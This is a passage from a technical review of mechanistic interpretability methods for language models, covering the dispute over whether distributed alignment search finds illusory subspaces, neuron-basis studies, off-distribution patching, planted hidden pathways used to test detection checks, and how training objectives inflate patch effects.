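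Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal in the heads is spread over many of them and has an effect only when they act together. Yet they take a slightly higher score for the MLP to mean that there is nothing to find there. They could reply that the heads reach 48% as a group, while nobody has shown a group of MLPs that does the same. That is a reason to think the MLP plays no part in the task, but Makelov and colleagues also think it plays none. A low IIA at one component does not establish this, and it does not help a researcher who scores patches by logit difference and sees an effect of 46.7%.

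The MLP's input must contain the position signal, because it is a rescaled copy of the residual stream just after the attention heads have written to it. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that the MLP layers carry little or no information about name position. The IIA of 0% at the MLP's input means that no patch there changed the answer by way of the MLP. IIA measures influence through a site, so it is weak evidence about what information the site carries.

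Another result resembles the disputed pattern. Wu and colleagues searched for the correct name, rather than its position, in the value outputs of attention heads in the later layers. Whole-state patching gave an IIA of 0%, while DAS found a 20-dimensional subspace with an IIA of 13%. They present this as a new alignment that ordinary patching had missed. Makelov and colleagues would ask why patching part of the state can have an effect that patching all of it does not.

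### One pair of facts

Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the factual-recall experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues tested each direction on the same pair of facts they had used to find it. An algorithm that only returns the source's answer predicts every successful patch. Any model that gives answers implements that algorithm somewhere, so finding a direction that matches it explains nothing. Wu and colleagues add that each direction overfits its single pair. A proper search would train on many facts and test on others, and success on the new facts would be evidence of a more interesting variable.

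The criticism does not apply to the name-order experiment. The two prompts in that experiment differ only in the order of the names, so the correct answer to both is "Mary", but the patch should make the model answer "John". An algorithm that returns the source prompt's answer would fail every time. The learned direction also worked on new prompts.

Even for the facts, overfitting explains why DAS so easily found a direction for every pair, but not why those directions changed the output through differences that the down-projection ignores. Removing the directions' nullspace parts eliminated the effect, and replacing the whole hidden state hardly changed the two answers' logits. Single pairs are also a natural choice for a comparison with ROME, which edits one fact at a time. The conference version kept this design, so its remark about small datasets is the only visible concession on this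 point.

### Which parts count as units

None of these arguments gives a reason to prefer h₃ to the disputed direction. Both give perfect IIA in the three-neuron network, both pass the rescaled rowspace test, and patching either one puts the network in a state that no input produces.

Makelov and colleagues argue by comparing a direction with the component that contains it. We can treat h₁ and h₂ as one component, corresponding to the MLP, and h₃ as another, corresponding to the residual stream that runs past it. Patching the whole first component gives the state (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching only the disputed direction inside that component changes the output to 5. Patching part of the component therefore has an effect that patching all of it does not, which suggests that the patch itself produced the effect.

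The comparison assumes that h₁ and h₂ belong together. In the rotated description that Makelov and colleagues give, the axes are v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a disconnected axis d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and a dormant axis d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3. Suppose a researcher takes v as one component and the plane of d₂ and d₃ as the other. The direction of h₃ lies entirely in that plane:

(0, 0, 1) = −0.82 d₂ + 0.58 d₃

Now h₃ mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Patching the whole plane gives the state (3, −2, 5), and the output is −4 + 5 = 1.

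| Component | Output after patching all of it | Direction inside it | Output after patching the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 |
| d₂ and d₃ | 1 | h₃ | 5 |

The verdict has reversed, although the network still computes the same function with the same states. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation by which to judge others illusory. They also admit that explanations in terms of components are not automatically better than ones in terms of subspaces.

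For a real transformer, they rely instead on the boundaries between components. Attention heads contribute most in tasks that rearrange text from the prompt, while MLPs seem more involved in recalling facts and common word pairs, so an explanation that mixed the two would be more complicated. This is a reasonable argument from simplicity, and Wu and colleagues do not propose a rival set of components. But it justifies only the boundary around the MLP, and the network can also be redescribed without crossing that boundary.

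### Unused, or cancelling

Wu and colleagues rotate only the first two neurons. One new axis is the disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the other is (−1, 1, 0)/√2. With h₃ left alone, the three contributions to the output are

x − x + x

On this description, the network adds two copies of its input and a third term that cancels one of them. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching the first term gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and patching the last gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Patching the first two together gives 5 − 5 + 1 = 1. This addition explains all the results that looked strange. Wu and colleagues see this as a case where one network has several correct explanations, which can also happen with whole algorithms.

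The same redescription works for any disconnected direction d and dormant direction m. Let a state's value along d be c and its value along m be 0. Now replace these two axes with (d + m)/√2 and (d − m)/√2. The state varies along both new axes, and moving it along either one affects the output. Their contributions to the layer's output are

(c/2) Wm and −(c/2) Wm

so they cancel on every ordinary input. A researcher can therefore describe the layer as holding one direction that nothing reads and one that never varies, or as holding two active subspaces with opposite effects. Both descriptions use the same plane, the same states and the same weights, and they predict the same output for every patch. No amount of patching within that plane could show that one is right and the other wrong.

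Makelov and colleagues discuss this alternative at length in the full version of their paper and call it a conundrum. They prefer to say that the MLP is unused, for three reasons: individually strong features should rarely cancel almost exactly, the same kind of direction appears in an MLP with random weights, and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task.

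The appeal to rarity is the weakest of these. The cancellation here follows automatically from the choice of axes, so it doesn't require the remarkable coincidence of two separately learned mechanisms cancelling so precisely. Cancellation also occurs in real networks. Makelov and colleagues themselves cite attention heads that work against the correct answer, and the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues later measured are another example.

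The random MLP is much better evidence. That layer is untrained, so it cannot have learned two opposing mechanisms, yet it also contains a direction that can be described as half of a cancelling pair. Finding such a direction in the trained MLP is therefore no evidence that training put a mechanism there. This removes the main reason for believing that the trained MLP learned a cancelling pair, although it may still have done so.

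Evidence for a learned pair would be an ordinary input that changes one half without the other. Researchers believe in opposing attention heads because the heads are separate components, which they can observe and disable one at a time. In the MLP, if the state's value along d + m changed while its value along d − m stayed the same, its value along m would also change, and m would no longer be dormant. Whether a direction is dormant depends on the inputs, and the name-order prompts came from only three sentence templates. On more varied text, a direction that looks unused in this task might turn out to belong to a mechanism whose effects cancel on these prompts.

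For the task itself, the choice of description matters less than the vocabulary suggests. Either way, changing the name order on ordinary inputs changes the MLP's net contribution very little, and replacing its whole hidden state slightly favours the original answer. It would be a mistake to report that GPT-2 Small keeps the name order along the learned direction and that the Name Movers get it from there. Wu and colleagues define a faithful explanation by how a network behaves under the interventions that researchers perform, and by that standard the patch along this direction is a real, if weak, result. Makelov and colleagues ask what happens when nobody intervenes. A direction can meet Wu and colleagues' standard without explaining what the network does on its own, so part of the dispute over the word "illusion" comes from applying it to two different questions.

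### Neurons as units

The rotation that produces a cancelling pair leaves the MLP's boundary intact but mixes its neurons. Researchers would have a reason to object to the rotation if individual neurons were the natural units of an MLP. Several studies from late 2026 make that view of neurons more plausible than it was when the dispute began.

Cammarata argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons directly, without training another model to untangle them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values can mean different things.) Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as a single job. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI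 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models.

The essay also reinterprets a famous example from an image-recognition network, in which a representation of cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination. The researchers could find the information in the network and assumed that the network was using it, which is the same error that Makelov and colleagues warn about.

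Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, describe neurons as sparse and predictable units that people can describe concisely. They tested a Qwen model that selects parts of each layer for each token, with 4,096 neurons in the selected parts. When they kept only the 320 most active of these neurons in each layer, prediction loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same rise. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed grew about twentyfold, however, so a small share of a large network can still be too many neurons for anyone to follow.

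Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel, although an automated description of when it fires never mentions John. They find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons that mostly represent related concepts. They also report that adding neurons' output vectors steers a model about as well as trained methods do.

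According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Opinions about neurons do not match the sides taken in the earlier dispute. Potts signed the 2024 reply, but so did Arora and Wu, whose later work found circuits to be sparse in terms of neurons.

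If neurons are the right units, Makelov and colleagues have a reason to distrust arbitrary rotations inside an MLP. Patching a set of neurons gives each one the value it had in the source run, so the patch cannot change a neuron that has the same value in both runs. Patching the disputed direction in GPT-2 Small works only because it changes many neurons in fixed proportions.

But describing the network in terms of neurons also gives some support to the idea of cancellation. A direction in the nullspace rarely consists only of neurons that have no effect on the output. In the earlier example with W = (3, 4), the states (2, 1) and (0.4, 2.2) differ only along the nullspace. The first neuron's contribution falls from 6 to 1.2, the second's rises from 4 to 8.8, and the total stays at 10. The direction is disconnected from the output, but both neurons make real contributions, and the changes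 in those contributions offset each other. Patching only the second neuron would raise the output to 14.8, even though the patch uses no learned direction and gives no neuron an unusual value. Choosing neurons as units would prevent a search from mixing them freely, but a researcher who patched some of them could still mistake half of a cancelling pair for a variable that the network uses.

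## Interventions that put the network in states it never reaches

Some patches, like the one on the third neuron of the three-neuron network, create states that no ordinary input produces. A site's natural distribution is the range of states it takes on ordinary inputs and how often it takes them. A patched state outside this distribution is called divergent. Whether a divergent state misleads researchers depends on how the later layers respond to it.

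### How patches leave the natural distribution

Suppose a site has two coordinates and its natural states fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take a source state c + (r, 0) and a base state c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first coordinate gives c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

so the patched state lies about 41% further out than any natural state. Grant and colleagues use this as the simplest case of a theorem. Coordinate patches always stay within a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates can take. Among convex sets, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. DAS rotates the axes before patching, but a disc looks the same from every angle, so no rotation would help here.

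The theorem guarantees only that some patches diverge. If a researcher picks both states uniformly at random from the disc, about one patch in ten lands outside it.

Grant and colleagues therefore also measured divergence in language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested three methods: mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two groups' average states; sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction replaces the original state; and Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price task. They compared each method's altered states with the natural states it was supposed to reproduce, mainly using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match another set. For all three methods, the distance was larger than between two sets of natural states. They caution that this shows only that divergence occurs, not that the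 methods' conclusions are wrong.

Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a state to push a model towards some behaviour, can go much further. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), two steering vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, about 77 and 26 times the median natural changes in the corresponding states (2.74 and 0.78). Steps of natural size had effects close to zero. In one of the two settings, a vector made for a different task had a slightly larger effect (0.665) than the intended vector (0.544) when both had the same length. Such an effect is weak evidence of what the intended direction normally does.

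Even a moderate step can take a network outside its natural states if those states lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model between states that represented different average values of a set of numbers. Moving in a straight line from one group's centre to another's produced predictions far from the target distribution, while following the curve kept them much closer.

Whole-state patching avoids this problem at the patched site because the new state comes from a real run, but the rest of the network still holds values from the base run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the natural indirect effect, which whole-state patching measures, therefore includes interactions with the states of other components. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, these interactions hid the importance of some components and exaggerated that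 of others.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it does not affect the computation a researcher wants to explain. The simplest case is a change in the nullspace of the next weight matrix. They extend this to all the later layers together, so that a change is harmless if adding it to any natural state leaves the output unchanged.

Divergence can also be harmless outside the nullspace. Suppose later layers depend only on whether a variable b is positive, and b tends to be large when another variable a is large. Patching a small positive b into a state with a large a may create a pair of values that never occurs naturally. The network still responds correctly because b is positive.

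Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the intervention. A dormant direction is one example. Grant and colleagues construct another with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

- Unit 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

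Each unit replaces a negative result with 0. The network adds the three units and answers A if the sum is positive. Classes A and B each have two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to a B state to turn it into an A.

| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
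| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A. The first relies entirely on unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states, while the second works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A. Someone who saw only the answers would count both patches as successes.

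Grant and colleagues suggest checking such a patch by moving the patched state to the nearest point between the natural A states. The first patch then stops working, which they take as confirmation that it depended on an unnatural state. But the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network gives this average a sum of 0. The second patched state moves to the same point, so the second patch fails too, although it used an ordinary unit, and the check can't distinguish the two patches in this example.

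A hidden pathway may also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the network scores three answers. A's score is the sum of unit 1, unit 2 and half of unit 3, B's is always 0.25, and C's is unit 3 plus a context value minus 1. After the first patch, A and B both score 0.25, and the network breaks the tie in favour of A. With a context value of 0, C scores −0.5 and the patch seems to work. With a context value of 1, C scores 0.5 and wins, whereas in an ordinary run it would score 0 and lose. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

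Whether divergence is harmful depends on the researcher's claim. In a conference talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguished finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. The first patch in the table is good evidence that unit 3 can produce the answer A, but bad evidence that the network uses unit 3 to recognise A. Similarly, a nullspace change is harmless to a claim about a layer's total output but may be harmful to a claim about what each neuron contributes.

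This distinction clarifies the disagreement over cancelling pairs. Grant and colleagues consider a layer that computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input and so always cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, so the network gives the source's answer, but h₃ and h₄, which determine every ordinary answer, still have their base values. Wu and colleagues had treated a similar cancelling pair as part of one correct description of the three-neuron network. Grant and colleagues, who include Christopher Potts, a signatory of that reply, count this patch as pernicious for claims about the original mechanism. They doubt that exactly balanced weights are common in practice, though they note that inputs with little variety could produce the same effect.

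### Training patches to resemble natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent (CL) loss to DAS. For each patch, the hypothesised algorithm specifies which values its variables should have afterwards. The researcher finds ordinary inputs with those values and averages their states to get a target, h_CL. In the price task, if a patch should make the amount count as between the two prices, the target comes from prompts where it really is between them. The loss for a patched state ĥ is

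L_CL = ½|ĥ − h_CL|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

and DAS minimises εL_CL + L_DAS, where ε sets how much resemblance matters compared with producing the right output.

In the price task, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Natural states with the required values were rare in the original data, so Grant and colleagues had to generate prompts to supply them. They also tested a version that applies the loss only within the subspaces that represent variables. On artificial states with ten classes, training with this loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 along the relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. IIA was above 99% for both. The resulting alignments also transferred better to a new set of classes with different spacing.

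IIA was above 99% with either loss, so output accuracy alone would not have shown which patches were more natural. But the CL loss reduces harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence, and it needs natural examples of every combination the researcher wants to create. It also acts only at the patched site. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to tell which divergences are harmful.

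Researchers have started to use stopgap checks for unnatural states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched state if its Mahalanobis distance from the average natural state exceeds 2. This distance measures each departure relative to the natural spread in that direction. The library labels a flagged patch pernicious if it changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference, and harmless otherwise. Successful patches nearly always have large effects, so any that are flagged will probably be labeled pernicious, whatever mechanism they used. The threshold of 2 is also odd, because under the library's stated formula the average squared distance of natural states equals the number of dimensions. A typical natural state of 768 numbers would therefore score about 28 and be flagged.

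*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes a more careful check on Gemma 3. The altered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. States drifted about equally far at several token positions, but the interventions affected the answer at only one of them. This is good evidence against general damage to the model, but even a small change might have activated a specific hidden pathway at that position.

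### Planting hidden pathways

To find out whether such checks work, researchers need cases where they know which mechanism produced the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, site and pathway type.

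Each main task has two possible answers. In the agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each patch in the residual stream is meant to make the model give the answer that fits the source prompt.

A planted unit sits in a later layer and reads the input x to that layer's MLP at the last token. It computes

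a = max(0, u·x − b)

where u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value that u·x takes on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 4, for example, b might be 4.2, and the unit outputs 0 on every prompt. A patch that raises u·x to 5.2 activates it. They scaled most units so that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation changes the logit difference by about 3.

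Each configuration has 24 such units. Half use directions along which natural states vary a lot, so a patch can activate them by pushing an ordinary value too far. The others use directions along which natural states hardly vary, like the dormant directions of the earlier dispute. There are four types of pathway:

- **Silent** pathways write directly to the output from new units.
- **Hijacking** pathways send their signal into one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
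- **Distributed** pathways spread it over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and clip each one so that it stays within its natural range.

Silent, hijacking and distributed pathways make individual neurons take unusual values. Liu and Chen call these pathways unit-visible. With an in-range pathway, only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran every intervention with the pathways switched on and again with them switched off, then compared the outputs. A patch that gives the desired answer only when the pathways are on is a wrong-mechanism success.

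### Why distance from natural states fails

Liu and Chen first tested whether distance at the patched site could identify these successes. One measure was the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state. Another, local PCA distance, was the distance from the patched state to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect measure.

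Neither distance had an AUROC above 0.62 on any task. On the gender task, both had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let a small change in the state change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Reversing the measure to treat nearby states as suspicious would not work generally, because the AUROCs for agreement in the Pythia models were close to chance.

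Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Grant and colleagues proposed a procedure that isolates the unnatural part of a patched state, adds it to other natural states and measures how much their outputs change. It was also inconsistent, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

The distances did better when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and asked which interventions depended mainly on a planted pathway. But researchers interpret successful interventions, and the distances mostly failed on those. So a reassuring measurement at the patched site, like the one for Gemma 3, can't establish that a patch worked through the normal mechanism.

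### Testing the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity after the patched site. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each MLP neuron in the later layers, record its range at the last token separately for each answer, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Apply the patch and note the answer and the logit difference LD.
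3. Apply the patch again, but limit every later neuron to its recorded range for that answer. Do this one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it. Call the new logit difference LD_clamped.
4. Calculate how much support for the answer disappeared, relative to a typical ordinary margin:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD on ordinary prompts|

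Suppose a typical ordinary margin is 4 and a patch produces "she" with a margin of 5. If limiting the neurons reduces the margin by 4, to 1, HPC is 1. If no later component reads the change, the margin stays at 5 and HPC is 0, however far the patched state is from natural ones.

For the unit-visible pathways, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model. This result partly follows from the test's design. A silent unit always outputs 0 on ordinary prompts, so the test switches it off, which is almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to label the successes. They describe these pathways as a sanity check.

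The in-range pathways are a harder test, and the AUROC on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Liu and Chen then added a step that moves each later layer's activity towards nearby natural activity before limiting individual neurons. With this step, the AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but reached only 0.48 on gender in Qwen and 0.57 on gender in GPT-2 Small. A method that finds hidden pathways well in one model can thus be useless in another, and a researcher studying an unmodified model would have no labels to tell which case applied.

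Results for single configurations are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the AUROC of the basic HPC test fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages over many configurations are more reliable.

### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

Gradient descent readily found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with unit-visible pathways present, 81–100% of its successes got more than half of their margin from those pathways. When they exaggerated the patch, even directions learned before the planting used the pathways in 31–77% of successes.

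On agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low figure for GPT-2 Small to the model's strong natural signal for agreement, which makes a shortcut less necessary. The in-range pathways accounted for fewer successes, 6–25% on gender, perhaps because clipping limited how much each neuron could contribute.

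They also ran a version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions of greatest natural variation at the site or the direction DAS had learned in the unmodified model. On gender, it still succeeded in 8–26% of attempts with unit-visible pathways, and planted pathways dominated 76–100% of those successes. With much of the genuine signal excluded, the search found another way to produce the answer.

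In GPT-2 Small, Liu and Chen tried to prevent this by penalising DAS for unusual activity in later layers, whereas the CL loss compares states at the patched site. For unrestricted DAS on gender, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on unit-visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This is the best result for any safeguard in the study. But the penalty helped only when the search could still reach the genuine signal. With restricted DAS, planted pathways still accounted for 92–100% of the remaining successes on gender.

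These experiments show that DAS will use a shortcut if there is one. They cannot show how often ordinary training creates shortcuts, because Liu and Chen built these ones into the network and chose how strongly each affected the answer.

### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to the original models and added the indirect object task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if HPC exceeded 1, meaning that limiting the later neurons removed more than a typical ordinary margin. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 Small and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

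Restricted DAS gave the only substantial exception. Here Liu and Chen varied how many directions of greatest natural variation the search had to avoid.

| Model and task | Directions excluded | Successes | Suspicious successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, three tasks together | 1 | 2,232 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 1 | 154 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 4 | 155 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 32 | 55 | 2 |
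| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 1 | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect object | 1 | 206 | 0 |

Restricted searches look less worrying in Pythia-6.9B than they did with planted pathways. They succeeded in 24–33% of attempts on average, but no success relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. Liu and Chen infer that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded direction, so a restricted search can succeed for legitimate reasons. Their inference fits Wu and colleagues' view that networks spread information widely.

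In Qwen, about 30% of the successes on agreement were suspicious when the search had to avoid one or four directions. The search succeeded in only 6% of attempts, so suspicious successes make up about 2% of all attempts. They all occurred at the last token in layer 20, where whole-state patching produced no suspicious successes and ordinary DAS produced 2 out of 808. The neurons involved were active on ordinary prompts, but the patch pushed them outside their usual range.

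Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows which mechanism produced the answer. Later layers may compensate when HPC limits a neuron, which could make the patch look more dependent on that neuron than it was. The natural ranges also come from the same narrow set of prompt templates as the interventions, so a value that never occurs in sentences about keys and cabinets might be common in other text.

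In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The near-zero rates elsewhere therefore show that ordinary interventions in those models and tasks very rarely succeed by driving individual neurons to unnatural values, but give almost no information about how often they succeed through unnatural combinations of normal values. This is a serious gap, because a direction learned by DAS usually changes many coordinates a little.

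HPC also examines only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second MLP layer in the two largest models. It could miss a pathway that runs through attention or another token, and it would probably miss even the original example from GPT-2 Small, because the unusual step there happens at the patched layer-8 MLP itself and the activity in later layers may look normal.

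## When a learned part has a larger effect than the whole

Whole-state patching involves no learning, so it can serve as a baseline for any learned patch at the same site. A learned direction often has a larger effect than the whole state, even though it copies only part of that state. In GPT-2 Small, this was true of both the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted and the MLP direction they rejected. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

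A larger effect could be a good sign if DAS isolates a variable and leaves distracting information behind. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz argued that most of the excess comes instead from DAS's training objective.

### Adding up the parts

Let z be the logit of the source input's answer minus the logit of the base input's answer. Replacing the entire input changes z by an amount T, the total effect. At a given site, let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of z, which lists how much z changes for a small step along each coordinate. If the later layers respond in proportion to the change, whole-state patching changes z by w·Δ. Patching along a unit direction d moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so it changes z by

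(w·d)(d·Δ)

Now take a complete set of perpendicular unit directions, d₁ to dₙ. Their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

(w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (w·dₙ)(dₙ·Δ) = w·Δ

The left side is the dot product of w and Δ, written in new coordinates. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number, which means patching the rest of the state would move the output back towards the base input's answer.

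Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Changing the input affects only the first coordinate, but the output depends equally on both. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, as does patching only along the first coordinate. Patching along d = (0.92, 0.38), which is halfway in angle between Δ and w, has an effect of 1.31 × 0.92 ≈ 1.207. This patch moves the state by (0.85, 0.35), which is 0.15 less than the full patch along the first coordinate and 0.35 more along the second, which the input never changes. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the state by (0.15, −0.35) and has an effect of −0.207. This effect is negative only because the patch cancels the 0.35 added along the second coordinate, not because the direction contains a separate mechanism that opposes the answer.

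With w = (0, 1) instead, the output depends only on the second coordinate, which doesn't change. Patching the whole state now has an effect of 0, while patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1/2. That direction mixes a disconnected direction (Δ) with a dormant one (w), as in the original dispute.

The two examples differ only in the angle θ between Δ and w, which is 45 degrees in one and 90 in the other. For a direction at an angle φ from Δ towards w, the effect relative to the whole state's is

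cos φ cos(θ − φ) / cos θ

The ratio is 1 along Δ and again along w, and above 1 everywhere between them. It peaks halfway, at

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This gives 1.207 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. At 79.7 degrees, the median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output of real models, it gives about 3.3.

A direction can also have the form of the original illusion without having a larger effect than the whole layer. In the three-neuron network, patching along the disputed direction had exactly the same effect as patching the whole layer. But the angle there is about 72 degrees, and with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the direction with the largest effect would raise the output by 8.3, compared with 4 for the whole layer.

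In practice, researchers use one learned direction for many pairs of inputs. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest average effect that any single direction can have, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the average effect of the whole state, so researchers can calculate both before training. The largest single-direction effect does not always exceed the effect of the whole state. For example, if Δ and w both equal (1, 0) for one pair and (0, 1) for another, whole-state patching has an effect of 1 for each pair, but every direction in that plane has an average effect of 1/2.

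### Effect-seeking and target-aimed objectives

The training objective selects among the effects that the network and inputs make possible. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. If copying the whole state from the source run gives that answer a probability of 0.8, training still favours a direction that raises it to 0.99. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives effect-seeking.

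A target-aimed objective is lowest when the patch has a chosen effect, so it penalises overshooting. The main example is the squared difference between the patch's effect and T. Other methods, such as the difference of means between two classes of inputs, choose a direction without running the patch. If all pairs change the state along the same line, the difference of means gives the direction of Δ, and the formula predicts no excess.

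CDAS, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the same patch as DAS but a different objective. It minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for every possible next token in the patched run and those in the source run. The divergence rises again if the patch makes the desired answer more probable than it is in the source run. Bao and colleagues changed the objective because, they argued, maximising a probability makes steering prone to overfitting. Matching the whole distribution differs slightly from aiming at T, because words other than the two answers also count.

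### The last state before the output

The argument is easiest to test at the readout, the residual stream at the last token after the last layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this state alone, so patching all of it has an effect of exactly T.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS there on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and indirect object identification. Not every model could do every task, but 1,168 combinations of model and task had enough test pairs and a clearly positive T. In 1,124 of these, a separate search found a direction with a larger effect than T.

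| Training objective | Effect at the readout |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Above T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases; median of 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at T | Median distance of 3.0% from T |
| CDAS | Median of 0.91 to 1.06 times T, depending on the model |

All three objectives used the same data and the same random starting directions, so the differences in results come from the objective. CDAS was less consistent than its medians suggest, with individual cases ranging from −0.15 to 1.95 times T.

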